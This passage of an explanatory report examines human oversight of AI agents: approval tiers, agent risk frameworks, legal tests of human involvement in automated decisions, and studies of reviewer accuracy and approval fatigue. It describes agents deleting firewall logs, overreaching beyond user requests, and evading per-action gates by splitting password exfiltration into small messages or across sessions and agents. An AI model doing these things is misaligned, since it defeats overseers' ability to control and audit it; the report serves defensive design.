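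Cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) addressed who should make these assignments in joint guidance in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* describes this as a job for system designers, but including operators is important because the company that designed an agent may not know whether a particular server runs a test or a hospital's appointments.

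This rule is hard to reconcile with some agents at Feng and colleagues' level 4. An agent that asks for approval whenever it recognises an action as consequential is deciding for itself which actions need approval. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not recognise such actions reliably. In their example, the user can list the actions that need approval beforehand, which would satisfy the agencies' rule.

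The agencies advise organisations to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They want a human to approve any high-impact action in advance, and list resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records as actions where an error has serious consequences. They also say a human should review requests to delete logs before they are carried out. They suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that several agents and a human approve high-stakes ones.

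The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. High-impact actions still need approval, because an agent given a low-risk task may be able to take them. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting logs that might have been evidence of an attack. Someone who classified only the task of installing updates would have missed the deletion.

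### Combining influence, consequence and reversibility

The medical and drug schemes combine influence with consequence, while the schemes for single actions combine consequence with reversibility. A simple estimate of what an agent's mistakes cost needs all three:

expected loss per case = e × i × L × (1 − r)

Here e is the share of the agent's recommendations that are wrong, and i is the share of those that become the outcome. L is the loss if nobody corrects the mistake, and r is the share of L that someone prevents by undoing the action in time.

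Suppose an agent gets 5% of severity scores wrong and reviewers accept 80% of the wrong ones. Each mistake would do 10 units of harm, but correcting it the next day prevents 90% of that. The expected harm is 0.05 × 0.80 × 10 × 0.10 = 0.04 units per score. Suppose the agent also recommends when to publish the details of a flaw. Only 1% of these recommendations are wrong and reviewers accept only 20% of the wrong ones, but each mistake does 1,000 units of harm and nobody can undo it. The expected harm is 0.01 × 0.20 × 1,000 × 1 = 2 units per recommendation, fifty times as much, even though the agent makes fewer mistakes and has less influence.

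In this formula, i is the agent's influence when it is wrong. People in Berger and colleagues' datasets deferred to the AI less often when it was wrong than when it was right, so an average over all disagreements would overstate i. An organisation wants its reviewers to have a low i and a high rate of accepting good recommendations.

The value of r depends on whether anyone notices the mistake. The security firm could reopen any of its thirty-nine dismissed findings tomorrow, but if nobody ever looks at them, r is zero. An approve tier for irreversible actions would therefore miss some choices that could be reversed but never are.

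Multiplication has its own weakness, because one very small number can cancel a very large one. If the firm estimates the error rate for publication at one in a million, early publication looks harmless, but the firm has the least evidence about rare errors. It is safer to set the minimum human involvement by the size and reversibility of the loss, as AWS and Bahidika do. The firm can then use estimates of error and influence to decide where to add review, but not to move an irreversible action out of the approve tier.

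### When one dimension settles the tier

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) classifies whole agents. It scores each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, action authority, reversibility, data sensitivity and blast radius, which is how widely harm could spread. An agent is in Tier 1, low risk, if it scores 1 on every dimension, and in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2. It is in Tier 3, high risk, if it scores 3 on any dimension or its autonomy is at Feng and colleagues' level 5.

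Liu and colleagues give their example decision-support agent a total of 17 points, an average of 1.42. The agent only advises, and it scores 1 on autonomy, action authority and reversibility. But it scores 3 on data sensitivity because some agents of this kind handle regulated clinical or financial data, and that score puts it in Tier 3 with agents that act entirely on their own. They intended this result, arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property, as would happen if the tier depended on the average.

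The cut-off of 1.5 has no effect in this framework. An average can reach 1.5 only if at least one dimension scores above 1, and any such score already takes the agent out of Tier 1. It would therefore not have mattered whether the decision-support agent's average was above or below 1.5.

Rules based on the highest score also tend to put most agents in higher tiers. If each of the twelve dimensions had an independent 10% chance of scoring 3, then 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72% of agents would be in the top tier. Of Liu and colleagues' seven examples, four are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Even a code-completion tool whose suggestions have no effect until a programmer accepts them is in Tier 2, although their list of deployment models gives Tier 1 as the expected tier for such a tool.

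The scores also depend on who assigns them, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Under their rubric, an agent with full power to execute transactions scores 3 for action authority. They describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, but they give their example transaction agent only a 1, the score for read-only or advisory agents. It ends up in Tier 2, a lower tier than that of an agent that can only give advice.

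Tier 3 may be the right place for an agent that reads medical records, because a leak could do serious harm. But the tier doesn't show who makes the decisions. The controls Liu and colleagues list for it, such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, do not require a person to decide anything. A clinic might respond to the "high risk" label by adding approvals for an agent that already cannot act alone, which would leave patient records no better protected. To avoid this, an organisation should record which dimension produced the tier and match the control to it.

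### Low-tier actions that add up

Classifying each action separately creates the opposite problem, because a series of low-tier actions can add up to a higher-tier one. Bahidika calls this tier laundering. In one example, an agent reads a file of passwords, which is in the auto tier, and then sends 25 small messages to an outside server, each in the auto or notify tier. Together, these steps steal the passwords, which belongs in the approve or forbid tier, but no single step triggers a gate.

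Bahidika's remedy is software that monitors a moving window of recent actions. It counts changes, externally visible actions and reads of sensitive material, and compares the sequence with known dangerous patterns. If a count exceeds its limit, the next action needs approval. If the sequence matches a pattern, the action gets the higher of its own tier and the pattern's. With a limit of ten outside messages, a human would have to approve the eleventh, but the agent would already have sent ten pieces of the password file.

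Bahidika did not test this detector and describes it as the most important gap for future work. The detector keeps separate counts for each session, so an agent could probably stay below the limits by spreading the work over several sessions or passing part of it to another agent. Liu and colleagues give a group of agents the highest tier found among its members, but this doesn't solve the problem, because two Tier 2 agents remain in Tier 2 together even if one can collect confidential material and the other can send it out.

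Risk can also add up across actions that don't form a suspicious sequence. If each dismissed finding has a 1% chance of being a real flaw, thirty-nine independent dismissals have a 1 − 0.99³⁹ = 32% chance of including at least one. Bahidika's counts might not include any of these dismissals, since dismissing a finding need not change a system, contact anyone or read anything secret. Bahidika's separate proposal for action budgets, which limit how much an agent can do before it needs renewed authorisation, fits this case better. For example, the firm could require a review after every twenty dismissals.

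Bahidika also piloted the four tiers on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI-related harm. The April 2026 copy contained 1,449 incidents. Of these, 214 had agreed classifications under the newer scheme from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and 177 had enough information for Bahidika to assign a tier: 121 in auto, 9 in notify, 6 in approve and 41 in forbid. Bahidika argues that enforcing the tiers would most plausibly have prevented or reduced harm in the 26 forbid incidents where the AI system had medium or high autonomy.

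The pilot provides little evidence for that conclusion because Bahidika assigned the tiers using harm that had already happened, whereas an organisation has to assign a tier before it knows how an action will turn out. The forbid tier contained exactly the 41 incidents that caused actual tangible harm, whatever the system's autonomy. Bahidika also replaced reversibility, one of the framework's two criteria, with autonomy, and placed the 15 harmful incidents with low autonomy in the forbid tier in the main results but in the notify tier when estimating what the framework would have prevented.

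The three people who classified incidents for CSET agreed moderately to substantially once Bahidika converted their answers into tiers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.58 and 0.77. But they already knew how the events had turned out. The database also contains only incidents, so we can't tell from it how many harmless actions the same tiers would have blocked. A fairer test would give people a mix of harmful and uneventful actions, with only the information recorded before each action, and check whether the harmful ones ended up in higher tiers. The pilot also did not test the detection of actions whose effects add up.

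### One triage agent on three scales

Suppose a software company uses an agent to triage incoming vulnerability reports. The agent reads each report and the relevant code, and closes reports it considers mistaken or duplicate. It gives each remaining report a severity score and drafts a reply to the reporter. An engineer approves each score and reply before it takes effect. She sees the closed reports only if she looks for them.

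| Scale | What it classifies | Result for the triage agent | What settles the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Level 4, approver | The agent does the work and stops for the engineer's sign-off |
| Liu and colleagues | The whole agent | Tier 3, high risk | Details of unfixed flaws score 3 on data sensitivity |
| AWS | Each action | Autonomous for reading and closing reports, notify for scores, approve for replies | Impact and reversibility: the company can reopen a report or correct a score, but it cannot unsend a reply |

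The results differ because Feng and colleagues describe how the agent operates, Liu and colleagues use the worst score on any dimension, and AWS prescribes what a person must do before each action. If the company stopped requiring the engineer's approval and left her only the logs and an off-switch, the agent would move from level 4 to level 5 on the Feng scale. It would stay in Tier 3 on the Liu scale, which has no higher tier. On AWS's scale, replies would still belong in the approve tier, so the company would be breaking its own rule.

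All three results are compatible with letting the agent close reports without review. Its role is advisory for scores and replies but decisional for closures, where its influence is total because nobody reviews them. AWS's criteria allow this if the company treats a closed report as low-risk and easy to reopen. The engineer could check a random sample of closed reports each week to catch and reverse some mistakes without having to approve every closure.

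## Legal tests of whether a human decided

When an AI agent helps determine whether somebody gets a loan or a job, the law may apply its own test of who decided, regardless of the tiers an organisation chooses or how it describes the agent. Britain and California exempt a decision from their rules on automation if a person was genuinely involved in making it. Colorado's new law and the EU's AI Act apply when an AI system's output influences the result, even if a person approved that result. The EU's older data protection law is worded as a test of human involvement, but since 2023 the system's influence has also mattered under that law.

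### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made it harder to avoid the article by having an employee click "approve", which a literal reading seems to allow.

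SCHUFA is a German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It scores how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan, by assuming that they will behave as people with similar characteristics have. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase the entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

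Article 22 has three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The CJEU found that all three were met:

- **Decision:** The GDPR does not define the word, and the CJEU gave it a broad meaning that includes calculating a credit score.
- **Automation:** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.
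- **Effect:** The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit. The court applied the automation condition to the score, so a bank employee's signature on the refusal made no difference.

The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision. SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for such decisions, and the bank would generally be unable to explain the score because it did not have the information. OQ then could not get a full explanation from either.

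Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute on scoring authorised SCHUFA's practice. That court had serious doubts because the statute regulates the use of scores, not their production.

The judgment does not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. A bank that refuses 97% of applicants with low scores resembles the banks in the case, but one that refuses 60% is harder to classify. Even the 97% rate would not prove that the score influenced the bank's decisions, because it only measures how often they agreed with the score. The Wiesbaden court avoided this problem by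 also finding that the score normally determined whether the lender would offer a contract.

It is also unclear how far the reasoning extends to an organisation that runs its own model. Such an organisation can explain its own scores, so the CJEU's worry about a gap between two companies is less relevant. A court might then pay more attention to what the organisation's employees did.

### How much a person must do

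The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22, and its provisions on automated decisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

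A significant decision that fails this test is usually still allowed, but the company must inform the person, hear her views, provide human intervention if she asks for it and let her contest the result. The Act sets tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, gives more detail in draft guidance. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

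- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects reviewers to do this for every decision about a person, before the organisation applies it. Spot checks are not enough, and neither is helping to design the system. In one example that the ICO accepts as a human decision, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning.

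Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) described the guidance in August as not yet final, so it could still change. The Information Commissioner must also prepare a statutory code on AI, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases.

The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who could have vetoed a decision but never looked at it would satisfy this test, but not the one for companies. In Baum and Laux's terms, the intelligence services need only a human on the loop.

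California's privacy agency, the CPPA, regulates automated decisionmaking technology. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the definition, which covers technology that processes personal information and replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Substantial replacement means using the output to make a decision without human involvement. Syrenis, a privacy software company, quotes the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

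A business whose reviewers meet all three conditions is therefore outside the ADMT rules. Otherwise, the business must let consumers access information about the technology and opt out of its use. The CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* confirms that these duties apply only when a business uses ADMT for a significant decision. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT part, according to The National Law Review.

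### How much the system's output may count

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies when a system's output "materially influences" one of these decisions, which means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or recommending a result. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the 2024 law also covered outputs that were merely capable of altering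 the outcome.

Unlike in California, human review does not automatically exempt a decision. ZwillGen suggests that if someone reviewed every case independently, a company might still argue that the output had no material influence. Withholding the output in randomly selected cases would test that claim.

The law also exempts systems that only summarise or organise information for human review, as long as they produce no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. This exemption may be hard to apply, because a summary that omits an applicant's most relevant job could hurt her chances as much as a low score would.

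Companies must notify people that they use such a system. After an adverse outcome, they have 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language, and the person can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the output. The reviewer must also consider available, relevant primary evidence and must not default to the output. These are the most demanding requirements for a reviewer in any of these laws, but they apply only after the decision, at the person's request and "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these rights.

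The EU's AI Act classes several uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already completed, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human assessment, or do preparatory work. Human approval of the output is not one of these conditions. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption.

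Human oversight is instead required for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard its output and stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

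US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's budget office issued in April 2025. It classes AI as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. AI can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess and monitor its effects, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. "Principal basis" appears to be a higher threshold than Colorado's, since a score that is one of five equally important factors could materially influence a decision without being its principal basis.

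Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires more human involvement when a decision's effects are more serious. Federal departments use a questionnaire to assign each system one of four impact levels, from level I (minor, brief and reversible effects) to level IV (very serious and irreversible effects). The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, but could still approve the system's recommendation without examining it.

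| Law or rule | Trigger | Human role | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a significant effect, including a score on which a third party draws strongly | Human intervention if the person asks | Prohibited unless an exception applies |
| UK Act of 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Human intervention if the person asks | Duties to inform, hear and allow a challenge, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
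| California's ADMT rules | A significant decision that technology makes without human involvement | A reviewer who meets all three conditions takes the decision outside the rules | Rights to access and opt out |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Output that materially influences a consequential decision | Meaningful review after an adverse outcome, on request and where commercially reasonable | Notice, explanation and a chance to correct data |
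| EU AI Act | A listed high-risk use, unless the exemption applies | Trained overseers who can override or stop the system | The full set of high-risk duties, from December 2027 for hiring and credit |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Output that is a principal basis for a decision affecting rights or safety | Oversight suited to the use | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals |
| Canada's Directive | A federal administrative decision, classified by impact | A human makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Requirements that increase with the level |

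### A hiring recommendation approved in a minute

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to screen 200 job applicants. The agent reads their CVs and written answers, scores each applicant out of 100 and recommends whom to reject. One applicant scores 41. The hiring manager sees the score and a three-line summary. She could open the CV, but after a minute she clicks "reject" without doing so.

In the UK, this rejection is probably a solely automated decision. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its work on recruitment, describes a similar case in which a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. A manager can see everyone's answers but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections rubber-stamped. The ICO also found that most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using the tools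 to make them.

The manager would also fail California's second condition, because she did not analyse the other relevant information. Her authority to change the result and her understanding of the score would not make up for this.

The length of the review alone does not determine the outcome in either place. Suppose the job requires a nursing licence, and the manager spends only a minute opening the application and finding that the applicant has none. She has checked a decisive fact herself, so her involvement is probably meaningful. But a minute is rarely enough to weigh a whole application. Spending ten minutes on each of the 200 applications would take more than 33 hours, compared with 3 hours and 20 minutes at one minute each. The company therefore needs a record of what its managers looked at as well as what they clicked.

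Different applicants for the same job can also get different legal treatment. If the manager carefully reads the twenty best applications, a person has decided those cases. The rejections of the other 180 may still be automated decisions, in which case the company owes those applicants the UK safeguards. The ICO expects employers either to provide these safeguards or to involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate.

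The position under the GDPR is less certain. If an outside supplier produces the scores and the company rejects nearly everyone with a low one, the SCHUFA judgment suggests that the scoring is itself an automated decision. That would be true even if the manager read this applicant's CV, because the Court looked at how lenders generally used the score. If the company runs the agent itself, a court might give more weight to her review.

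Under Colorado law, the agent's recommendation probably materially influenced the rejection, so the company would have to explain the agent's role and offer a review. The manager could not satisfy the review requirement by repeating her one-minute check, since she would again be defaulting to the output and ignoring the primary evidence. Under the EU AI Act, the agent is high-risk whatever she does, because it profiles job applicants. M-25-21 and Canada's Directive would not apply to the company because they bind only government bodies.

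If the manager had instead studied the whole application for half an hour, the British and Californian rules on automated decisions would very likely not have applied. The EU AI Act would still apply, and Colorado's law might too. A company that operates in all these places therefore can't rely on careful review alone to avoid all of these rules.

### Which security decisions these laws reach

Most of these laws protect individuals when an organisation makes a decision about them, but the choices in the Tarnpack case were about software. The agent evaluated code when it gave the flaw a severity score of 8.8, and neither that score, accepting a patch, nor choosing a publication date involved anyone's personal characteristics. A hospital that installs the fix too late could harm thousands of patients, but Article 22 would not treat the delay as an automated decision about any of them.

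The laws can apply when a security system takes action against a person. The ICO says automatically freezing someone's bank account on suspicion of fraud can be a significant decision. If an agent dismissed an employee for copying confidential files, that would be an even clearer case. Locking her work account for ten minutes while someone checks probably would not be significant, but locking out a freelancer for a month could be, because she could lose a large part of her income.

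A bank may need to freeze an account within seconds, before a person can look at it, but the ICO counts a person's involvement only if it comes before the decision takes effect. UK law usually allows the bank to act automatically if it provides the required safeguards. Under the GDPR, the bank must qualify for one of the exceptions, and the regulation's preamble mentions laws that authorise automated decisions to monitor and prevent fraud.

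Colorado's definition of automated decision-making technology leaves out firewalls and anti-malware, and its definition of a consequential decision leaves out activities relating to technologies used for cybersecurity or fraud prevention. Employment decisions are otherwise within the law, but an employer might argue that the second exclusion covers even a dismissal based on a security agent's warning, and the text doesn't settle whether it does. California's exclusion is narrower. According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers firewalls and antivirus software only if they do not replace human decision-making.

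Two of the rules extend beyond decisions about individuals. M-25-21 includes effects on critical infrastructure, so it could cover a federal agency's AI agent that decides when to shut down part of a power grid's control system for a patch. The EU AI Act treats some AI safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk, but according to its preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity do not qualify.

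Other laws govern security work, such as those on computer misuse and on reporting exploited vulnerabilities. They mainly regulate what an organisation must report and which systems it may access, not whether a person or an agent made the choice. If the security firm wants a person to decide when to publish the details of the Tarnpack flaw, it will have to impose that requirement itself.

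## What human review catches and what it misses

A firm that requires a person to approve an agent's recommendations still has to find out how many bad ones that person will stop. Three quantities describe the reviewer's work. The hit rate is the share of bad recommendations the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good ones the reviewer stops. Capacity is the number of recommendations the reviewer can examine in a given time.

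### The arithmetic of a review queue

Suppose an agent sends an engineer 300 proposals in an eight-hour day. If she takes no breaks, she has 96 seconds for each one. That may be enough to confirm that an update is going to the right server, but not to understand a long patch. At the earlier rate of 30 minutes per proper check, she could examine only 16 of them.

Suppose that in 96 seconds she can recognise 60% of bad proposals, and that she also refuses 6% of good ones. What this achieves depends on how often the agent is wrong:

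| Share of proposals that are bad | Bad proposals per day | Caught | Missed | Good proposals refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 18 | 12 | 16 | 53% |
| 1% | 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 18 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 18 | 1% |

As the agent improves, fewer bad proposals get past her, but a larger share of her refusals are mistakes. At an error rate of 0.1%, she catches a bad proposal about once every five and a half days and refuses about 100 good ones in the meantime. She might reasonably conclude that her doubts are usually unfounded and start refusing less, which would also lower her hit rate. The table assumes a constant hit rate of 60%, so it probably overstates how many bad proposals she catches when the error rate is low.

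Automated review involves the same trade-off. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which an automated check approves or blocks commands in place of the user. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast first filter blocked 8.5% of ordinary commands and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examined the blocked commands, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous commands missed to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases.

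Whether review is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Ignoring the reviewer's time, it pays when

e × h × L > (1 − e) × f × C

where e is the share of proposals that are bad, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. L is the loss from a bad proposal that goes through, and C is the cost of refusing a good one. With the engineer's rates and an agent that is wrong 1% of the time, L must be about ten times C. If the agent is wrong 0.1% of the time, L must be about 100 times C. Publishing a flaw too early could easily cost that much.

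### Reviewing advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without seeking other information or giving that information proper weight. Researchers have mostly studied this bias and its opposite, unwarranted distrust, in people who receive a recommendation and then make the final choice.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54).

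One of the experiments shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. On the bird task, people corrected more errors than they introduced, so accuracy was 17 percentage points higher than the AI's alone. On the hotel task, they introduced more errors than they corrected, and accuracy was 4 points lower. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Across all the experiments, showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

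The AI systems in these experiments are several years old, and AI has probably overtaken people on more such tasks since then. If so, more decisions now fall in the group where giving a human the final say lowered average accuracy. But average accuracy counts all mistakes in a task equally, so a reviewer who introduces ten trivial errors and prevents one disastrous one would look harmful in these data.

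We also can't apply these results directly to the approval of actions. Wrongly refusing an action often causes only a delay, while overruling correct advice produces a wrong answer, so an approver can tolerate more false alarms. But an approval request interrupts other work, whereas advice usually helps with a question the person had to answer anyway.

### Approving actions one at a time

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the 18 actions the assistant attempted went beyond what the user had asked for, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of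 the actions the task required. These are roughly the engineer's rates in the table above. Participants spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, about 8 seconds each.

In this group, 79% refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% refused to let it call the airport to confirm the flight. Some people may have wanted the call, so not every approval was a mistake.

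A second group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They stopped only about 40% of the seven actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the first group, even though they saw fewer requests (10.9 on average instead of 18). Yan added some members of this group later without random assignment, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

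Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers took part in coding sessions where a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary permission requests. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue.

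Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic doesn't report their false-alarm rate. Those who got through more than 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. But fatigue can't explain why testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session.

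Part of the explanation may be that approval requests contain so little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in actual products consist of a raw command on a single line.

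Many people stop reading permission requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss the requests, and only 3 read them carefully. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those commands are harmless, so the figure doesn't show how often users miss a harmful one. It isn't evidence of trust either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving. A company therefore shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as permission to automate the decision.

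Reviewers might catch more dangerous actions if they had fewer requests to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that refers 500 actions a day to a person can be less safe than one that refers five, because a tired reviewer approves the dangerous action along with the rest. The argument rests on a model of fatigue, not on an experiment with people. If five of 500 actions are dangerous, a reviewer who sees all 500 and catches 10% of the dangerous ones stops 0.5 on average. If a filter sends her only 25 actions, including four of the dangerous ones, and she catches half of those four, she stops two.

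This gain depends on the filter sending her the right actions, because she never sees the ones it lets through. It also depends on her using the extra time to look more carefully, which Yan's second group apparently did not do. Microsoft still favours this approach and would refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

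### Reviewing finished code

Finished code gives a reviewer more to look at than a single command does. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks with a visible error in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

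Reviewers found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them whether they were sure would have revealed little. Programming skill helped. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

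A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The effect needs a larger test, because the second figure comes from six people and Dissanayake and colleagues found no difference when they simply compared catch rates for hidden defects before and after a visible failure.

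Security flaws are particularly easy to miss because code can do everything the user asked for and still be unsafe. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only 2 participants in 14 coding sessions caught security problems that nobody had pointed out to them. One noticed that the AI's code for updating a user's profile took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could change someone else's account. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns.

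Three of these experiments had known errors and counted how many people stopped:

| Experiment | What people reviewed | How common the errors were | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of every action | Everyday actions by an assistant | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code | Hidden defects in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Anthropic | Commands by a coding agent | 1 request per session | 14% |

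People stopped a smaller share of errors in the experiments where errors were rarer, as one would expect if rare errors are harder to notice. But the experiments also differ in their participants, their tasks and how obvious the errors were, so they don't isolate the effect of rarity. To isolate it, an experiment would need to give similar reviewers the same errors and vary only the number of good proposals between errors.

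Field data suggest that people also check less over months of real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed reviewers of pull requests written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, the rate rose for 65% and fell for 35%. Better agents could explain this shift, but the reviewers' comments also showed declining effort, and the paper calls habituation the more likely explanation. It recommends rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long runs of approvals.

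### From approving to interrupting

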